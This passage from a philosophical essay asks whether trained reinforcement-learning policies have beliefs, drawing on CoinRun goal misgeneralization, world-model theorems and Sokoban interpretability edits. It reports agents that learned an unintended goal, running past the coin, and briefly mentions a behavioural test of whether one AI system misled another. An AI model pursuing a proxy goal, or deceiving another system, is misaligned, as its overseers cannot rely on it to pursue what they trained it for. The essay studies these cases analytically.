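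The people in the cinema obviously had beliefs about the popcorn, and could have said that it was stale. The test shows only whether a particular behaviour depends on what the agent wants, and a creature may have a relevant belief and still act out of habit. This seems true even of rats. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated a small part of the frontal cortex in rats that had trained for a long time. The rats' lever-pressing then depended once more on whether they wanted the food, so they had apparently kept their knowledge of what the lever did. A believer therefore needs some states that can serve different goals, but it need not use them in everything it does.

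Habits don't settle whether a state must be decoupled from any single response to represent anything at all. Artiga denies that it must. He notes that philosophers rarely argue for the requirement, and that those who do usually use the argument he answered in his reply to Burge. Nanay's pragmatic representations also support Artiga's view, since the state that guides a hand to an apple can be wrong even if it serves only that grasp.

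A better argument for the requirement is that decoupling makes content more definite. As Papineau notes, a frog's tongue strike can catch a fly, fill the frog's stomach, put nutrients into its blood and help it reproduce. We could describe the state behind the strike as about any of these benefits. An animal with desires can want one specific result, such as catching the fly, and this settles what its beliefs have to be about for its actions to succeed. Papineau concludes that simpler states have content only relative to whichever larger biological system we consider them part of. This makes the frog's state a less clear case of representation, but a state with relative content still differs from one with no content, such as having a kidney stone.

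Artiga's question is easier to answer for belief. When we say that the woman believes there are cookies in the cupboard, we imply that she can use this information whatever she wants. If a state sent her to the cupboard even when she wanted to avoid cookies, we would call it a habit or a compulsion. Decoupling, in the sense of being usable for many goals, therefore suits belief much better than it suits representation. It also fits success semantics better than learning or constancy does, because the belief clause already compares the actions a belief would produce when combined with different desires.

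Even as a cut-off for belief, though, this requirement still admits the controller that keeps separate records. The record that heating makes the room warm leads the controller to turn on the heating when warmth is welcome and leave it off when warmth is unwelcome. Both choices are right if heating does warm the room, so by the belief clause the record means that heating warms the room. The controller needs to store only four facts to do this. We could exclude it by requiring more than two goals, but in Dickinson's experiment the rats' knowledge of the chain also served only two, relieving hunger and thirst. The rats differ from the controller in how much else they know and want, which an experiment on a single action cannot measure.

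## What do the cut-offs say about trained AI policies?

The controller with separate records was an invented device that stored four facts. Real AI policies can be far larger, and researchers can retrain them, change their surroundings and edit their internal states, so they make good test cases for the cut-offs. The policies discussed here learn from reward. Language models differ because they first learn to predict text.

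### How a policy learns and then stops learning

In Q-learning, a common method that Butlin describes, a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. After each action, the program adjusts its estimate in the direction of this error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward that the action brought, s′ is the situation it led to, and a′ is the best action there. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

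Suppose a robot has to go from room A through room B to a charging dock, and it gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the dock. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each error in full. On the first trip, the estimate for going forward from B rises to 1. The estimate for A stays at 0, because the estimate for B was still 0 when the robot left A. On the second trip, the estimate for going forward from A rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The robot now prefers to go forward from A, even though that move brings no reward itself, because the next move does.

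Once a policy performs well enough, developers often freeze it, meaning they stop adjusting its parameters, and put it to use. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the assumption behind this practice, that learning means finding the solution to a task rather than continuing to adapt.

A frozen policy can still respond to experience if its network carries an inner state from one moment to the next. What it observed earlier then affects what it does later, even though its connections no longer change. If a belief has to be a state that experience can change, these temporary states are better candidates than the connections.

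### Four kinds of policy

Policies of at least four kinds can come out of such training:

- A lookup table stores a separate estimate for each action in each situation.
- A network trained for one reward calculates its choice from its input. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Researchers had to train it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one game when they trained it on another.
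- A goal-conditioned network takes its goal as an extra input, so the same network can go to the kitchen or to the living room.
- A planner with a learned model predicts what different actions would lead to and chooses the one with the best prospects. A well-known example is MuZero, which searches ahead through a model of its environment.

All of these policies meet the learning requirement, even in Butlin's stricter version, because they came to act as they do through the results of earlier actions. Even a very simple system can meet it, as the example of the thermostat that wires itself showed. Freezing a policy does not change how it was trained, so frozen policies meet it too. Only the requirement that experience can still change the state distinguishes between the policies, since it excludes a frozen lookup table.

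Constancy distinguishes the lookup table from the other policies. If the table's input is a camera image, two pictures of the same room in different light are two unrelated entries. If the input is "room A", the designers have already recognised the room for it. A network that plays well on levels it has never seen has to treat different images alike, so it probably has some constancy, at least if the term is read broadly.

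A trained policy may keep something constant that its designers didn't expect, though. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the network went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.

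Of the proposed cut-offs, decoupling separates the policies most clearly. A frozen network trained to collect coins has no input that could indicate that coins are now worthless, so developers would have to retrain it. A planner can keep its predictions separate from the value of each result, as the controller with separate records does. But a predictive model trained for a single reward may leave out facts needed for other goals.

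A goal-conditioned network also changes its behaviour as soon as its goal changes, but this does not show that any one state serves several goals. Suppose a building has ten rooms, and a table lists the best move from each room to each of the ten. The table's 100 entries handle every goal, yet each entry serves just one. A goal-conditioned network could in principle work in much the same way. The verdicts on the four policies are therefore as follows:

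| Frozen policy | Learned from results | Constancy | States that serve many goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Only if designers build it into the input | No |
| Network trained for one reward | Yes | Probably, if it copes with new images | Training gives no reason to expect them |
| Goal-conditioned network | Yes | Probably, if it copes with new images | Possibly, but behaviour alone does not show it |
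| Planner with a learned model | Yes | Depends on how it forms its model | Yes, if the model covers what the goals require |

### What counts as success once the reward stops?

Success semantics needs a goal before it can assign content, and a frozen policy no longer receives any reward that could define one. We could say that the policy succeeds when it achieves what brought reward in training, what its behaviour now seems aimed at, or what its users want. For a network trained on one reward, these standards can conflict. For a goal-conditioned network, the goal it receives is an obvious choice, although that goal comes from its users, much as a thermostat's comes from whoever sets the dial.

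The best-known conflict comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play it and rewarded them only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

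They sometimes got the coin, but this seems to have been mostly because it lay in their way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later article about the same game, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

We could describe the agents as wanting the coin and believing it was at the far right, or as wanting to reach the right-hand end and having no belief about the coin. Both descriptions fit the agents' behavior on the training levels, because every successful run ended at both the coin and the right-hand end. As with the cookies and cabbages, the belief and desire clauses permit either description.

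The agents ran past a visible coin, which suggests that they did not want it, but an agent that wanted the coin and was certain the real one lay at the end would do the same. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues implies that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations unless we limit which beliefs we may attribute.

Langosco and colleagues found further evidence when they made the end wall permeable. An agent looking for a coin that had always lain beside the wall should stop there or come back. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. So even saying that the agents wanted the right-hand end is not quite accurate, since they didn't treat any particular place as their destination.

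The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated how much reward would follow and helped correct the policy during training. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest when the character was touching the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to them. These estimates are poor candidates for desires, because the critic does not choose a frozen agent's moves. If they showed what the agent wanted, it should have stayed at the wall.

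The history of training supports a different answer. Training preserved the tendency to move right because it led to the coin. So on the usual version of teleosemantics, the function of that tendency is to get the coin, and the state that causes it means that the coin is to the right. That state became false when the researchers moved the coin. Pietroski's kimu, which climb towards the red sunrise each morning, raise the same conflict.

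I think neither a belief about the coin nor a desire to reach the end is well supported. Both descriptions assume that the agents had beliefs and desires that could vary separately, and nothing in these experiments suggests they did. The agents had learned to move right and avoid obstacles. The states that guided them around obstacles may well have been representations, but those states served a single fixed pattern of behaviour.

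The agent-versus-device comparison does not distinguish between the descriptions either. Langosco and colleagues applied it to policies in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent, whether the policy went to the goal's new position or to the old one.

Slightly different training produces agents that follow the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that went to the coin wherever it was placed, although the coin's position in training varied only within the rightmost 20% of each level. Such an agent must have an inner state that varies with the coin's position. This state too may serve only one goal, though it is natural to read it as meaning that the coin is in a certain place.

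### Acting as though something were true

Some AI researchers define belief by behaviour alone. Francis Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate this definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*.

The definition must also require that the agent would act differently if it observed the opposite. Otherwise a lectern would count as believing everything, since it does the same thing whatever is true. By this definition, the original CoinRun agents had no belief about where the coin was, because they acted the same way whether they saw it at the far right or elsewhere. The agent trained with more varied coins responds to the coin's position, so it can have a belief about it, including a false one if a decoy misleads it.

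This definition is useful for testing whether one system has misled another, because a researcher can apply it without knowing how either system works inside. But it is about as liberal as the wide reading of success semantics. It implies that the blanket control in a cold draught believes the room is cold, because the control acts as though it had observed a cold room and would act differently if its sensor registered warmth.

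### Can a capable agent do without a model of the world?

If a policy can achieve many different goals, its behaviour has to reflect how its surroundings work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim for goal-conditioned agents. The agents' goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also be a choice between sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

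The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities governing what happens do not change.
- The agent can observe the whole state of the environment and has at least two actions to choose from.
- It does not choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. Here δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best agent.

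Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of it, P̂, from the agent's choices. For n greater than 1, the error is limited as follows:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 51, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If the agent is instead allowed 99% of the maximum failure on this measure (δ = 0.99), the estimate is just as accurate when the agent is competent at goals up to depth 5,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. If P is 0.001 and the perfect agent's maximum depth is 51, the error can be about 0.006, which is larger than P, so the agent's choices may not be enough to tell whether the event is possible at all.

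The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. One goal is to press a red button and then have the door open at most r times in ten attempts. The other is to press a blue button and then have it open more than r times in ten attempts. A perfect agent chooses whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. When r is 6, the probability of at most six openings is about 35%, so it presses blue. When r is 7, the probability of at most seven is about 62%, so it presses red. An observer can tell from this switch alone that the door opens on roughly 65% to 74% of attempts. More attempts would narrow the range.

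Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The result is different for agents whose goals must all be achieved by their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities, and that we can't infer useful limits on any of them from its choices. To get a warm room at the next step, an agent only has to know that heating is more likely to work than doing nothing. It would make the same choice whether heating worked 90% of the time or 20%. So if a thermostat is good only at such immediate goals, we have no reason to credit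 it with a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. For agents that choose at random in a fully observable environment, the extension requires a failure rate δ below one half and gives a less precise estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires. The conclusion is therefore hard to avoid by appealing to randomness or limited observation.

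### What sort of model is it?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for models that predict what happens next, video generators and learned simulators, among others. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of probabilities for what each action leads to. Such a model includes how often a door opens, but not whether there are cookies in the cupboard right now, because that is part of the current state, which their agent observes.

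An older theorem uses "model" in a much weaker sense. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A thermostat might seem to illustrate this, since it has one switch position for a cold room and another for a warm one.

Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treat this set of responses as the model, but the response could be the same in every state. If the best policy in a permanently cold building is to leave the heating on, a switch stuck on would count as a model of the building. Nobody could use it to predict what would happen if the heating were off. The 2025 theorem rules out such cases because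 the model it recovers includes the consequences of actions the agent does not normally take.

### Does the agent use the model we recover?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, but doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. This matters for success semantics because, on that view, beliefs have to cause actions.

Suppose an engineer works out the best action for every goal, situation and stage of progress, and stores the answers in a lookup table. The table meets the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem applies to it. An observer could infer that the door opens 70% of the time from the entries that lead to the red and blue buttons. The engineer used that figure to choose the actions, but the table stores only the actions and never uses its entries together.

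Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering them all would soon be impossible to store. It seems that a network of limited size could hardly handle all these goals without reusing some information, which is a reason to expect shared states in very general agents. However, the original proof needs competence at only n carefully chosen goals, and a small table could handle those. The theorem's conclusion can therefore hold even when the argument from limited storage does not apply.

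The controller with separate records is the reverse case. It uses its record of what heating does, but all its goals concern the next step, so an observer could not work out from its choices how reliably heating works. Whether a system uses a model is therefore a separate question from whether its choices reveal one.

The theorem also leaves little room for the agent to be badly wrong about the probabilities, because it recovers the true ones, within a margin of error. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that instead recovers the agent's own view of the world, assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. This variant allows for serious mistakes, but it assumes that the agent has a model, and someone who doubts that the agent has beliefs wants to know whether it does.

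### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a state by changing the state and seeing what happens. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a separate model to search through.

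Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict two things from the network's activity at each square: whether the character would later step onto the square, and from which direction; and whether the character would push a box off it, and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the picture of the board, so the information was probably already in the network rather than computed by the probes.

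Together, these readings looked like a plan. Routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they were blocked. When the researchers made the character wait for five steps before moving, the readings predicted its actions more accurately.

The researchers then edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally chose the short one. They altered its activity so that squares on the short route registered as ones the character would never use, and pointed it towards the start of the long route. In other levels, they did the same for the route of a box. As a comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route:

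| Layer edited | Character's route edited | Random edit | Box's route edited | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network uses these states. After the edits, it solved the level by the route the researchers had chosen, so the edits did more than disrupt its play. This kind of evidence goes beyond the theorem because it identifies particular inner states and shows what they cause.

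Richens and colleagues warn that such methods can be circular. If we assume that an agent will adapt sensibly when we alter its inner model, we have already assumed that it has a model of causes and effects. The objection has less force here, because Bush and colleagues measured the change in behaviour rather than assuming it, and for some edits it often failed to occur.

A stronger reason for caution is that the edited states are more like intentions than beliefs. A state that predicts a push to the left also helps cause it, so it both describes the push and directs it, as in Millikan's example of the dentist appointment. The network also has only one goal, to solve the puzzle. It seems to use the same information about a wall to reject one route and choose another, which is more flexible than anything a thermostat does. But the experiment does not show that it could use that information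 for a different purpose.

One could test this by training a goal-conditioned network on a similar puzzle and editing a single internal state, such as one that registers whether a door is locked. If the edit made the network avoid the door when fetching a box but wait beside it when hiding, the same state would be helping the network pursue different goals. The evidence would be stronger if training had never included that combination of door and goal.

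### Agents that may have no beliefs

A policy may be an agent even if it has no beliefs. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Butlin thinks we may reasonably say that those that search ahead using a model can act for reasons. On this view, a policy trained on CoinRun could be an agent without acting for reasons, while MuZero could be an agent that does act for reasons.

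More recent papers draw the line in different places. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent must be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions. On that view, if the CoinRun agents could not do this, they were not even minimal agents. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues instead that an agent can have intentions without planning. Psychologists use "System 1" for the fast, automatic thinking that lets people do familiar things without deliberating.

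The comparison with System 1 makes it plausible that some purposeful behaviour needs no planning, but it gives weaker support for attributing beliefs to a network. The cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn out of habit still knew it was stale and could have warned a friend. A network trained for one reward may have a habit without any such knowledge. To credit it with a belief about the coin, we would need evidence that it could use the coin's position for something other than getting the coin.
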